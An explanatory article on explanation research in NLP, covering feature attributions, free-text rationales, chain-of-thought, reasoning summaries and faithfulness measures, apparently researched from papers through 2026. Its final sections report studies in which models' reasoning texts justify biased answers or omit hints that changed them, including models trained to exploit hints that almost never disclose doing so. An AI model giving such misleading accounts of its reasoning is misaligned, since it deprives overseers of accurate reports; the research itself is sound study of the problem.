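# Explanation research in natural-language processing after large language models

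## What an explanation is and what large models changed

Explanation research in natural-language processing (NLP) is the search for ways to tell people why a language system produced the output it did. NLP is the field that builds systems to read and write human language, such as translators, spam filters and chatbots. For most of the field's history, such a system could label a review as negative or pick an answer out of a passage, but it could rarely give a readable reason, so researchers built separate tools to work out the reasons from outside. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write a reason themselves. Researchers now disagree about whether that text is an explanation, and about what to study next if it isn't.

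### One refusal, four explanations

Take an invented case. A bank gives a language model a loan application in plain sentences. The applicant is 29, has driven a delivery van for seven months, earns £2,100 a month, pays £950 in rent, missed two card payments last year and lives in a district called Elmfield. She wants to borrow £12,000. The model outputs "refuse". She asks why, and the bank could hand her any of these:

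1. Her own application, with the words "missed two card payments last year" highlighted.
2. A list of numbers: Elmfield 0.65, missed payments 0.15, everything else zero.
3. A paragraph: "Two missed card payments in the past year, and rent that takes almost half of monthly income, suggest that the applicant would struggle with repayments."
4. A technical note: units in the model's middle layers respond to the district name and push up the score of the word "refuse"; other units respond to the missed payments and push it up a little.

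The highlighted words are an *extractive rationale*, a part of the input marked as sufficient to justify the answer. The marking can be wrong, but anyone with access to the model can test it by deleting the rest of the application, running the model again and checking whether the answer is still a refusal.

The numbers are a *feature attribution*, which gives each part of the input a score estimating how much it influenced the output. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of explanation methods, describes two well-known ways to get such scores. LIME fits a simple, readable model to the large model's behaviour around one input and takes the scores from the simple model. SHAP uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for splitting a payout among players. Suppose the model's probability of refusal is 0.1 when the file contains neither the district nor the missed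 payments, 0.2 with the missed payments alone, 0.7 with the district alone and 0.9 with both. Adding the district first raises the probability by 0.6, and adding it second raises it by 0.7. Its score is the average, 0.65. The missed payments add 0.1 or 0.2, so their score is 0.15. The two scores sum to 0.8, the full increase from 0.1 to 0.9.

This is easy with two facts, but twenty facts have 2<sup>20</sup> combinations, which would take over a million runs of the model, so in practice people estimate the scores. The user also has to decide what "removing" a fact means, which Palikhe and colleagues list as a difficulty alongside the amount of computation. Deleting "Elmfield" may give a different score from replacing it with the name of a richer district.

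The paragraph is a *free-text explanation*, which gives reasons for an answer in ordinary sentences. It is also a *self-explanation* if the model that gave the answer wrote it. The technical note comes from *mechanistic interpretability*, which tries to describe the mechanism inside a network, including its components and the paths between them. A related technique, *probing*, trains a small classifier on the model's frozen internal representations to find out what information they hold. A probe could test whether the district can be recovered from a given layer. Palikhe and colleagues repeat a known criticism of probing, that the classifier may have learned the task itself, in which case its success is little evidence about the model.

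Unlike older systems, an LLM can imitate the other forms of explanation. In *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) take one prediction, that a customer who found a product "expensive but of high quality and very useful" will buy it, and show three self-explanations of it. These are a line of reasoning, a list of the important words, and a *counterfactual*, which is a changed version of the input used to see whether the answer changes: had the review called the product expensive and not very useful, the prediction would have been no purchase. But a list of important words that a model has generated is still only text. It looks like item 2 in the bank's list, but nobody has run any of the million versions of the input to produce it.

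### Two questions inside one "why"

*Explanation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the outline for a tutorial at the North American computational linguistics conference (NAACL), sorts explanations first by what they explain. Some explain a model's prediction, while others explain something else, such as an event or the solution to a problem.

The slides of the same tutorial, *Explanation in the Era of LLMs* (2024), illustrate the difference with two cases. In the first, a baseball thrown straight up at 15 metres per second rises 11.48 metres. The explanation is conservation of energy: all the kinetic energy has become potential energy at the top, so the height is v²/2g. This explains why the answer is right, and it would be the same whoever had worked it out. In the second, an assistant, Bob, takes a competitor's product launch off his boss's calendar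 and sends an analyst instead. The question "Why did you do that?" is about Bob, so a general essay on how executives should spend their time would not answer it.

In the loan example, the two questions are "why are missed payments a bad sign?" and "why did this model output 'refuse'?" Anyone can answer the first from a textbook on lending without examining the model, but the second requires evidence about this particular model. The bank's paragraph can be read as an answer to either question, and much of the confusion in this field starts with this ambiguity. A model trained on a lot of writing about credit can produce the textbook answer whether or not the missed payments affected its output.

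### Faithful, plausible, useful, minimal

Zhu and colleagues name four properties of a good explanation, and say the list is incomplete. *Faithfulness* means that the explanation accurately reflects the reasoning behind the model's prediction. *Plausibility* means that the intended audience can understand it and finds it convincing. *Usefulness* means that it helps the user reach a goal set in advance. *Minimality* means that it contains no more factors than necessary.

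Suppose the model outputs "refuse" whenever its probability of refusal is above 0.5. Removing the missed payments from the file lowers that probability from 0.9 to 0.7, so the model still refuses. Removing only the district lowers it to 0.2, and the applicant gets her loan. The paragraph about missed payments and rent is therefore plausible, because a loan officer would find it reasonable, but unfaithful. The missed payments did not decide the outcome, and the rent, with a score of zero, had no effect. The highlighted phrase also fails as an explanation, since on its own it produces a probability of 0.2, below the threshold for refusal.

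For the reverse case, the tutorial slides use a copy of the model's weights, an example borrowed from Jacovi and Goldberg, who wrote an influential 2020 paper on the definition of faithfulness. The bank could send the applicant a file of several billion numbers. The file would contain every cause of her refusal that lies in the model, but it would convince nobody. It would also fail minimality badly. A less extreme version is the single sentence "the model refused because the application contains the word Elmfield". This is short and close to the truth, but many applicants would assume that someone had made a mistake.

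How useful an explanation is depends on who asks for it. The developer who has to repair the model wants to know about Elmfield, while the applicant may care more about whether £8,000 would have been approved. Zhu and colleagues warn that one explanation may not be able to have all four properties. They give the example of minimality and plausibility, which can conflict because people often find a fuller story more convincing than the one factor that caused the decision.

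An explanation can also be faithful when the model's behavior is flawed. If a model refuses a request because of a bias, a faithful explanation describes that bias. An explanation of a wrong answer can likewise describe accurately how the model reached it.

The definition of faithfulness is difficult mostly because "reasoning process" can be read in different ways. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) uses "process" for the model's entire causal computation from input to output, and treats it as an ideal that every explanation method can capture only in part. On that reading, no explanation short of the weights is fully faithful. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets a weaker standard. It defines an explanation as an account of why and how the model produced an output, and counts it as faithful if it gives a correct *causal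 abstraction* of the computation, meaning a simplified model that leaves out most of the arithmetic but correctly represents the important causes and the relations between them. "Elmfield, and to a small degree the missed payments" could meet that standard. This reading seems more workable because it lets one short explanation be better than another, though someone still has to decide which causes are important.

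### What large models changed

The most visible change is that explanations became fluent and easy to produce. Researchers used to pay people to write free-text explanations and then train models to imitate them, with mixed results. An LLM needs only a few examples in its prompt, or none. Zhu and colleagues report that LLM explanations can match human ones and that readers sometimes prefer the LLM's. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this fluency to training on an enormous range of human writing, followed by tuning on human ratings of the models' answers. Both steps favour text that people find sensible, but neither involves comparing a stated reason with the computation behind it.

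Meanwhile many of the older tools stopped being practical. Zhu and colleagues note that many scoring methods require too much computation because the models and their training data are so large. Methods that use gradients, which measure how a small change in an input would shift the output, need access to the model's internals, and companies often don't release those. Agarwal and colleagues call such methods "nearly impossible" to apply to models that are both this large and this closed. In a table of methods in the survey by Palikhe and colleagues, every method that needs internal access was run on BERT, GPT-2, T5 or another model of that generation, all small by current standards, while every method listed for GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 works without it.

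Access may be the harder of the two obstacles to overcome. Some developers look inside their own large models. Barez and colleagues cite work that traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 and found that the model's own account of its method did not match. Outside researchers cannot repeat that on a model whose weights are closed. Even when the tracing succeeds, a bank customer can do little with a circuit diagram. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that mechanistic work in general is accessible only to people with advanced expertise. Self-explanations appeal partly because people without that expertise can read them.

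Surveys of the field had to change how they classify explanation techniques after large language models arrived. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) divides the techniques by how people use the model, with one group for models they retrain for each task and another for models they simply prompt.

The most important change, though, is that one system now produces both the answer and the explanation. LIME sits outside the model, so its explanation can be inaccurate but has no influence on whether the applicant gets her loan. In contrast, a request for reasons in a prompt is part of the model's input, and Herrewijnen and colleagues point to evidence that asking a model to explain itself can change how accurately it answers.

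*Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) reserves the word "rationalisation" for explanations that come from humans, or from a model that has learned from human explanations. On this view, such text may help convince people of a prediction but should not be used to explain the model. Every LLM has learned from millions of human explanations, so it is hard to tell from the text alone whether an LLM's account of itself is a rationalisation or a self-explanation.

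### Three texts that people confuse

"The model's reasoning" may refer to any of three pieces of writing, and evidence about one does not necessarily apply to the others.

A *chain of thought* is intermediate reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 centimetres. The model writes out Pythagoras' theorem, gets a hypotenuse of 13, adds the three sides and answers 30. An LLM generates text piece by piece, and each piece can depend on everything before it, so the model can use the 13 from one step to calculate the sum in the next.

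An earlier step in a model's reasoning text can affect a later one, but it need not. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* defines when it does. A step *s<sub>c</sub>* has a direct causal relation to a later, non-adjacent step *s<sub>t</sub>* if and only if removing *s<sub>c</sub>*, while keeping the question and all the other steps before *s<sub>t</sub>*, changes the meaning of what the model then writes as *s<sub>t</sub>*. A reader who sees "therefore" assumes such a relation, but there may be none.

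A chain of reasoning that affects a model's answer may still explain it poorly. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) separates causal dependence, where the answer depends on the reasoning text, from explanatory faithfulness, where the content of that text informs a reader about the factors behind the answer. A model might use words differently from people, in which case its reasoning text would affect the answer but mislead readers. The paper therefore recommends measuring the two separately.

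Users of the big commercial models usually see a *reasoning summary*, if they see any reasoning at all. OpenAI does not expose its models' raw reasoning but offers developers an optional summary. In an example from its documentation, a model is asked for the capital of France. The summary describes a plan to keep the answer brief and perhaps add some of the city's charm, and the answer is a single sentence naming Paris. Anthropic's documentation page *Thinking* states that the visible text from Claude is "never the raw chain of thought". A different model writes the summary, and the model that did the thinking never receives it. Many current Claude models show no reasoning text by default.

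Anthropic states that its summaries preserve the key ideas, but customers cannot check this because they don't have the raw text. Anyone who treats a summary as an explanation therefore faces two possible gaps, one between the summary and the chain and one between the chain and the computation. Models with public weights remove the first gap. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, written for companies that host this open-weight model, says to return the raw chain with the response by default. It also notes that OpenAI's hosted models will not offer this for the time being.

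The last of the three is the *explanation requested afterwards*. The bank's clerk reads "refuse" and types "why?", and the model writes a new text with the application and its own answer as input. The answer already exists, so this text cannot have helped to cause it. It can still be accurate, since people often describe their reasons accurately after the fact, but it is not a replay of the chain of thought. Anthropic warns that on several current Claude models, a request that tries to elicit the internal reasoning in the reply may be refused.

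Few studies compare these texts on the same test. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) compares two of them, chain-of-thought traces and explanations addressed to the user. It measures how well each helps an observer predict a model's answers, and reaches the same conclusions for both. This is some reason to think the two differ less than they seem to, at least on that measure.

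### The agenda in 2026

The field's main conference has noticed that these questions are open. ACL, the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, took "Explainability of NLP Models" as the special theme for its July 2026 meeting in San Diego. The call for papers defines explainability as methods for making a model's internal decision-making transparent and understandable to humans, and suggests five groups of questions:

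- How must explanation methods change for different model architectures, and could one framework evaluate explanations across all of them?
- How can researchers measure the quality of an explanation rigorously, and which metrics capture faithfulness and plausibility reliably?
- Can explanations reveal when a model relies on sensitive attributes, and can they help to reduce social bias during training?
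- Can explanations help people to find and repair faults in the training data, such as spurious correlations or wrong labels?
- Are there directions or "knobs" inside a model that control broad behaviours, such as declining to answer an unanswerable question, and can researchers design models that are more interpretable to begin with?

The organisers separated the theme from the conference's regular track on interpretability and analysis, but asked that theme papers focus on the model's internal workings, which is roughly what an outsider would expect the regular track to cover. None of the five topic groups mentions free-text explanations by name or covers whether an explanation helps a patient or a loan applicant make a decision. The call welcomed other topics, but it emphasised the model more than the person reading about it.

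Recent work offers four views on what to do next. Barez and colleagues hold that a chain of thought is not enough to explain a model unless someone has verified it by other means. Mayne and colleagues would judge an explanation by whether it helps an observer predict the model's answers on related inputs, such as a second heart patient who differs from the first only in age. Herrewijnen and colleagues consider self-explanations plausible but doubt their faithfulness, and want researchers to design and test them for *actionability*, or how well they help someone make an informed decision or take a concrete step. The fourth view is that researchers should rely less on the model's prose and either explain its internals directly or build models whose workings people can follow from the start.

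## How models came to explain their own answers

Before 2018, hardly any datasets contained written explanations that could teach a language system to explain its answers. Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) created one, *e-SNLI*, by paying more than 6,000 crowdworkers to explain the labels in an existing dataset of about 570,000 sentence pairs.

### Learning from explanations that people wrote

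Each pair consists of a premise and a hypothesis. The premise can *entail* the hypothesis (if the premise is true, so is the hypothesis), *contradict* it, or do neither (*neutral*). One pair has the premise "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and the hypothesis "An adult is walking away, empty-handed". Its label is contradiction, and the worker's explanation is "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed."

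Workers saw the correct label, highlighted the words that mattered, and then used those words in an explanation of their own. Camburu and colleagues searched the explanations for uninformative templates, such as "just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]", and collected new explanations for the 11% that matched. They still found errors in about 10% of the explanations, and in almost 20% where the label was entailment, which can be hard to explain when the inference is as obvious as that a man leaning over a truck is touching it.

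There was good reason to want explanations as well as labels, because shortcuts that work for labels mostly fail for explanations. A model can guess many of the labels without using the premise, since words like "sleeping" and "nobody" appear mostly in contradictions. Camburu and colleagues trained a network that received only the hypothesis, and it got 66 of the first 100 test labels right. When they trained the same kind of network to write explanations, only about 7 of the first 100 were correct.

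*Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning* (Rajani, McCann and colleagues, 2019) introduced Common Sense Explanations (CoS-E), a dataset of explanations for CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. The first version had about 8,500 explanations. Workers saw the correct answer before writing each one.

So in both datasets, people received a label they had not chosen and explained why it was right. A model that imitates them learns to answer the textbook question from the loan example, "why are missed payments a bad sign?" Its training data contain no examples of a system reporting how it reached its own decision.

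By 2020 a single model could both label a text and explain the label. In *WT5?!*, Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020) started from T5, a Google model that treats every task as turning one text into another. They put the word "explain" in front of a film review and trained the model to output "negative explanation: the acting was terrible". This required no change to the model's design or training procedure. The largest version, with 11 billion parameters, got 92.3% of e-SNLI labels right, slightly above the previous record. When it was trained with only 100 human explanations, its e-SNLI accuracy stayed about the same, and its explanations still overlapped more with human ones than the 2018 system's did.

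CoS-E turned out to be poor training data for explanations. For one question, about what you fill with ink to print, the answer is "printer" and the explanation is "health complications". Crowdworkers rated the model's CoS-E explanations above the dataset's own, but this reflects the dataset's poor quality more than the model's ability. Narang and colleagues describe their results as human or superhuman, but warn that the model could "just make up a reasonable-sounding explanation". Their raters judged whether an explanation supported the label, so the ratings cannot rule this out.

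### Which comes first, the answer or the reason

The bank clerk asked "why?" only after the refusal, so the reply could not have influenced the refusal. Other systems write the reason before the answer, and the stick example shows how the order matters.

Camburu and colleagues built the explain-then-predict design from two networks. The first reads the premise and the hypothesis and writes an explanation. The second reads only that explanation and outputs a label. In the stick example, it outputs "contradiction" based only on the remark about using hands. If someone replaced that remark with "holding a stick does not mean walking away", the label would probably change to neutral.

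The explanation therefore did cause the label, but nobody knows why the network wrote that explanation. It may have responded to "empty-handed" as a word typical of contradictions, and then produced the sort of sentence people write for contradictions. Camburu and colleagues trained a classifier to recover the label from an explanation alone, and it succeeded 97% of the time. That makes the two-network design workable, but it also allows *label leakage*, where an explanation's wording gives away the answer without supplying a reason for it.

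Rajani and colleagues used a looser version of this design. A language model writes an explanation from the question and the answer choices, and a separate classifier receives the question, the choices and the explanation. The explanation can affect the answer, but the classifier doesn't have to use it. For a question about where to store spare linens near your socks, the language model wrote that a dresser drawer was the only place for linens, but the classifier did not choose "dresser drawers". But when Rajani and colleagues rewrote 50 explanations to be misleading, accuracy fell from 60% to 30%, so the classifier was using many of them.

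In **predict-then-explain**, the reverse design from Camburu and colleagues, a classifier first outputs "contradiction". A second component then takes that label and the classifier's internal representation of the two sentences, and writes the remark about using hands. Deleting the second component would not change the label, so the explanation cannot have caused it. The two components share a representation, but the design does not require them to use it in the same way.

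A model can give a sensible explanation for a wrong answer. In one test pair, the premise describes three young men in hoods standing in a quiet street facing the camera, and the hypothesis is that three people pose for a picture. The correct label is entailment, but the system predicted neutral and wrote that being in the middle of a street doesn't mean they are posing. Camburu and colleagues attribute the mistake to the network leaving out the words "facing the camera", which its explanation does not mention.

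Explanations can still affect answers in this design, but only through training. Learning to write explanations changes the representation that the classifier uses, which can improve or worsen the model's answers. The explanation of a particular answer comes too late to affect that answer.

WT5 generates the label and the explanation in one output. For the stick example, it would generate the string "contradiction explanation: holds a stick implies using hands…" one token at a time. The label is generated before the explanation, so the explanation cannot influence it. This is also true of predict then explain, but in WT5 one set of weights produces both parts.

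If the order is reversed, so that the model writes the remark about using hands before "so the answer is contradiction", the label can depend on the remark. It doesn't have to, because the model can still get the label directly from the premise and hypothesis. Marasović, Beltagy and colleagues (2021), in *Few-Shot Self-Rationalization with Natural Language Prompts*, call the explanations of such one-model systems "arguably more faithful" than explanations added from outside, because they are intrinsic to the model. That seems too generous, since producing the explanation and the answer with the same weights makes the relevant information available to the explanation but doesn't ensure that it is used.

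The terminology can be confusing. In *CAVE*, Ramnath, Pandey and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to decide whether two documents have the same author. The model writes comments on features such as punctuation and tone, then a score, then the answer. The paper calls these comments "post-hoc" explanations, although they come before the prediction and can influence it.

### From half a million explanations to 48

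Collecting human explanations for every new task is expensive, and the next step was to see how few a model could manage with. Marasović and colleagues assembled a benchmark called FEB (Few Explanations Benchmark) from four existing datasets:

- e-SNLI, described above.
- ECQA, multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge with five possible answers.
- ComVE, in which the model picks the more nonsensical of two sentences.
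- SBIC, in which the model labels a social-media post as offensive or not.

Marasović and colleagues gave a model 48 training examples per task and had it output an answer, the word "because" and an explanation. They repeated this with 60 random draws of examples so that the results would not depend on a lucky draw. They retrained T5 and UnifiedQA, a variant of T5 with extra training on question answering, at three sizes. GPT-3 was too large to retrain, so they put between 28 and 45 of the examples in its prompt instead. They did not search for a good GPT-3 prompt because testing each one cost $1,050.

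Three crowdworkers then judged each explanation by answering "Does the explanation justify the answer?" with yes, weak yes, weak no or no, scored as 100, 67, 33 and 0. They rated only explanations of correct answers, 360 per model and task, each alongside the human explanation of the same item. The table shows the average plausibility scores.

| Writer of the explanation | Parameters | e-SNLI | ECQA | ComVE | SBIC | Average |
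|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 or UnifiedQA, base | 0.2 billion | 16.7 | 25.5 | 13.8 | 58.0 | 28.5 |
| T5 or UnifiedQA, large | 0.8 billion | 32.7 | 30.3 | 25.6 | 61.8 | 37.6 |
| T5 or UnifiedQA, 3B | 2.8 billion | 41.6 | 34.2 | 33.4 | 64.2 | 43.4 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 42.4 | 45.1 | 42.2 | 72.7 | 50.6 |
| People | – | 77.4 | 70.9 | 77.2 | 79.8 | 76.3 |

Larger models give more plausible explanations on every task, but GPT-3 remains 25.7 points behind people on average. The SBIC scores make the models look better than they are, because the correct explanation for an inoffensive post is always "This post does not imply anything offensive", which a model can memorize. On offensive posts alone, GPT-3 scores 52.6 and people score 64.9. Entailment was again the hardest e-SNLI label to explain, with 27.1 for GPT-3 and 63.5 for people. The ECQA scores are less reliable than the others because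 the raters of GPT-3's explanations barely agreed.

More surprisingly, the model that wrote better explanations was often worse at the task. The 2.8-billion-parameter model was more accurate than GPT-3 on three of the four tasks, by 22 points on e-SNLI (87.4% against 65.4%), yet GPT-3's explanations were more plausible on all four.

### Reasoning in order to answer

The work described so far treats explanations as something a system owes its users, but chain-of-thought prompting uses them to improve the system's answers. In 2022 Wei and colleagues put step-by-step solutions in the prompt, and the model wrote similar steps before its own answer. *Explanation in the Era of LLMs* credits the technique with better results on multi-step problems such as mathematics, though the technique transfers poorly from easy examples to harder problems. Kojima and colleagues soon found that the instruction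 "Let's think step by step" could work without any examples.

Because writing out reasoning steps improved models' answers, researchers began training models on those steps. Zelikman and colleagues (2022) had a model write its own reasoning, then trained it further on the reasoning that led to correct answers. OpenAI took this much further with reinforcement learning for o1 in 2024, as did DeepSeek for R1 in 2025. In this method, the model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the text of the successful attempts more likely. The resulting chains of thought can run to many pages.

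Reasoning models can be trained without human explanations. WT5 learned to imitate explanations written by crowdworkers, whereas a reasoning model learns to write whatever tends to precede a correct answer. If the reward depends only on the final answer, the model isn't penalized for misdescribing its computation as long as the answer is right. DeepSeek reported that an early version of R1 mixed languages in its reasoning and was hard to read, so the company added a reward for using one language consistently. That made the text easier to read, but researchers have to train for faithfulness in other ways.

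### Does explaining improve the answer?

Explaining did not reliably improve the first systems' answers. The classifier in the e-SNLI study got 84.0% of labels right, both without explanations and when it wrote one after each label. Explaining first lowered this to 81.7%. It also raised the share of correct explanations from 35% to 64%, but the order was not the only difference between the two systems. The explain-first system also had an attention mechanism, without which only 50% of its explanations were correct. Camburu and colleagues had also chosen the predict-first system's settings for label accuracy alone.

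Explaining before answering raised validation accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 63.8% to 72.6%. The organisers then released a harder version with five answer choices instead of three. On its test set, Rajani and colleagues' system scored 55.7%, one percentage point below the same classifier without explanations.

Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, ran the comparison on four prompted models: OPT, GPT-3, InstructGPT and text-davinci-002. The last two are OpenAI models with additional training on instructions. They tested the models on e-SNLI, on a hard set of questions about encyclopedia passages, and on a synthetic puzzle. The puzzle lists facts such as "Danielle is a student" and "Mary hangs out with Danielle" among distractors, and the question is who hangs out with a student.

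Only text-davinci-002 clearly benefited. With explanations before the answers, its accuracy rose from 72.0% to 86.9% on the puzzle, from 77.7% to 82.4% on the passages and from 69.1% to 75.6% on e-SNLI. InstructGPT gained 4 to 5 points on the puzzle and the passages but fell from 56.8% to 41.8% on e-SNLI. OPT lost 11 points on the puzzle. Ye and Durrett suggest that the large gains reported elsewhere came from tasks that resemble running a program, such as adding long numbers, whereas their own tasks depend on reading a text.

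They also checked whether the explanations were *consistent*, meaning that the answer followed from the explanation, and *factual*, meaning that the explanation matched the passage the model had received. When InstructGPT answered the puzzle before explaining, 95% of its explanations were consistent but only 52% were factual. Typically, a faulty explanation supported the answer but misstated the passage. Even text-davinci-002 misstated the facts in 17% of its explanations when it answered first.

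The most detailed recent comparison, *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, August 2026), tested GPT-4o-mini, two Llama models and Mistral-7B on six benchmarks. Each prompt contained six solved examples, chosen from items the model had got wrong without examples. The study varied who wrote the explanations in those examples: the tested model itself, people (where the dataset had human explanations), GPT-4o-mini or o3-mini. Each writer had the correct answer. The table shows average accuracy in per cent over the four models and five runs, with the examples drawn at random. In the last column, the model gets no examples, only an instruction to reason step by step.

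| Benchmark | Examples without explanations | Own | Human | GPT-4o-mini | o3-mini | Step by step, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA (everyday knowledge) | 79.1 | 75.3 | 77.3 | 79.9 | 78.0 | 75.6 |
| e-SNLI | 72.4 | 71.1 | 72.6 | 70.1 | 60.8 | 59.1 |
| SNARKS (sarcasm) | 58.7 | 55.6 | – | 80.1 | 81.4 | 75.2 |
| Boolean expressions | 67.1 | 87.7 | – | 90.0 | 91.6 | 80.6 |
| Causal judgement | 61.9 | 65.0 | – | 65.0 | 65.4 | 64.8 |
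| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 72.4 | 69.0 | – | 76.8 | 76.5 | 80.9 |

Dhaini and colleagues conclude that explanations often help on the five non-mathematics benchmarks, especially if another model wrote them. The table supports this for sarcasm and Boolean expressions, with gains of more than 20 points. On ECQA and e-SNLI, the best explanations raised scores by less than one point over plain examples, and o3-mini's explanations lowered the e-SNLI score by almost 12 points. A model's own explanations did worse than no explanations on four of the six benchmarks.

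The cause of the large gains is also hard to determine, because the prompts that contain explanations also instruct the model to write its own. On Boolean expressions, telling the model to reason step by step raises accuracy from 51.6% to 80.6% without any examples, which suggests that much of the benefit there comes from writing out the steps.

The content of the example explanations matters somewhat. When Dhaini and colleagues shuffled GPT-4o-mini's explanations so that each example had the wrong one, accuracy was about 10 points lower than with matching explanations. With explanations from a different dataset, it was about 7.5 points lower. Both comparisons use a set of examples selected for faithfulness as the baseline. The models kept most of their accuracy even when the explanations were unrelated to the questions. All four models date from 2024, and newer ones that reason at length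 by default may react differently.

### Why a gain in accuracy does not show faithfulness

If a model becomes more accurate when prompted to explain its answers, that doesn't show that the explanations describe how it gets them. In one condition of Ye and Durrett's experiments, the prompt's examples gave the answer first and the explanation second, and the model did the same. This raised the accuracy of text-davinci-002 on the puzzle from 72.0% to 81.1%. Because the model wrote each explanation after the answer, its own explanations cannot have contributed to the gain, which came from the example explanations in the prompt.

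A model that writes its explanation first can still give a bad explanation followed by the correct label. In one e-SNLI pair, the premise describes a doctor and her assistant looking through medical manuals, and the hypothesis is that a man is eating a sandwich. One of Camburu and colleagues' systems correctly output "contradiction", but explained that a person cannot look at "a medical and a book at the same time".

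Dhaini and colleagues tested the link between faithfulness and accuracy more systematically. They scored each model's own explanations with two automatic measures of faithfulness and built prompts from the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring ones. Compared with randomly chosen explanations, the highest-scoring ones raised accuracy by about 1 point on average, and the lowest-scoring ones reduced it by about 4. These averages are some evidence of a link, but it did not hold on every task. On the sarcasm benchmark, under one of the measures, the least faithful explanations raised accuracy by 10.9 points and the most faithful by only 3.9. The two measures also disagreed on about half of the explanations, so neither is a reliable test of whether an explanation is faithful.

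Explanations can be useful even when they didn't help produce the answer. Ye and Durrett had InstructGPT answer the puzzle and then explain its answer. They checked each explanation against the facts in the text, and if it misstated them, they rejected the answer and moved on to the model's next candidate. This raised accuracy from 52.4% to 74.8%.

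## The case for checking stated reasons against the computation

Ye and Durrett's check shows whether the facts in an explanation are true, but not whether they influenced the answer. Barez and colleagues want researchers to also compare the stated reasons with the model's computation before accepting a chain of thought as an explanation.

An unfaithful chain of thought is most dangerous when someone has to act on it. In a hypothetical case from Barez and colleagues, a self-driving car's vision system detects a cyclist but classifies it as a static sign, while the chain of thought reads "no obstacles ahead". Engineers who trust this explanation will look for a fault in detection, when the fault is in classification. An obviously nonsensical explanation would do less harm because nobody would rely on it.

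### Four requirements

Barez and colleagues split their definition of faithfulness, a correct causal abstraction of the computation, into four requirements. Each can fail separately:

- *Causal relevance* means that each step makes a difference. Suppose a model writes "144 = 12 × 12" and concludes that the square root of 144 is 12. If someone deletes the line and the model still answers 12, the line was irrelevant.
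- *Causal dependence* means that the conclusion results from the stated reasoning. Take the triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 centimetres, and add the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" to the prompt. The model might write out Pythagoras' theorem as before and then answer 32. The answer came from the planted line, which the reasoning doesn't mention.
- *Completeness* means that the text discloses every critical cause. The bank's paragraph about missed payments and rent fails because it leaves out Elmfield.
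- *Soundness* means that the steps follow the standards of the subject, such as logic or law. A model might calculate the hypotenuse as 16, then silently use 13 and get the correct perimeter of 30. A reader who followed the written steps would get 33.

Soundness seems out of place as a condition of faithfulness. If a model adds incorrectly, an accurate report of its reasoning will include the mistake. Barez and colleagues accept that soundness is not strictly required, but then call all four requirements jointly necessary. This inconsistency only slightly weakens their case, which rests mostly on the other three requirements.

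### Planting a cause

Completeness is hard to test because people rarely know what caused a model's answer, so researchers add a cause themselves. They ask a question and record the answer, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different option. If the model switches to the hinted option, the hint probably caused the switch, and a complete explanation should mention it.

Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 on multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. In one version, they reordered the options in the prompt's solved examples so that the answer was always "(A)". In another, the user suggested an answer. The models often gave the wrong answer that the bias favored, and their chains of thought justified it without mentioning the bias. Accuracy fell by as much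 as 36 percentage points. Barez and colleagues attribute this drop to the reordered options, but the study tested three kinds of bias, so it is safer to read 36 points as the largest effect of any of them.

*Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how convincing biased reasoning can be. GPT-3.5 first reasoned that oil spills typically reduce the nutrients available to plants, which supported option A. When the prompt favoured B, it wrote that oil can break down and increase the nutrients. A reader who saw only the second text would have no reason to suspect that the prompt had influenced the answer. Chua and colleagues checked 1,040 answers that followed a bias. For most kinds of bias, none of the chains of thought mentioned the bias, and the highest rate of mention for the original GPT-3.5 was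 4%.

They also reduced the problem by training GPT-3.5 to give the reasoning it had written for unbiased prompts even when the prompt contained a user's suggestion. On new tasks, this cut the effect of such suggestions by 86%. It also cut the effect of other kinds of bias, which the training had not included, by 37% on average. The model's explanations became more accurate because the suggestions had less influence on its answers, even though its rate of mentioning them fell from 4% to zero.

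The best-known hint experiment on reasoning models is *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, by Chen and colleagues (2025). They inserted six types of hint into questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The hints included a user's opinion, a visual pattern, an answer in the prompt's metadata and information that would be unethical to use. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long chain of thought can still omit something that influenced the answer.

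Chen and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers modestly increased how often models mentioned the hints they used at first, but the gains levelled off. When training instead taught models to exploit hints for reward, the models mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

Both models date from early 2025, and newer results vary much more. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 reasoning models with public weights on 498 questions, using the same six types of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. When models changed their answers after seeing a hint, the rate at which they acknowledged it ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, released in December 2025. A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did. The rate also varied by type of hint and was lowest for consistency hints,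 at 35.5%.

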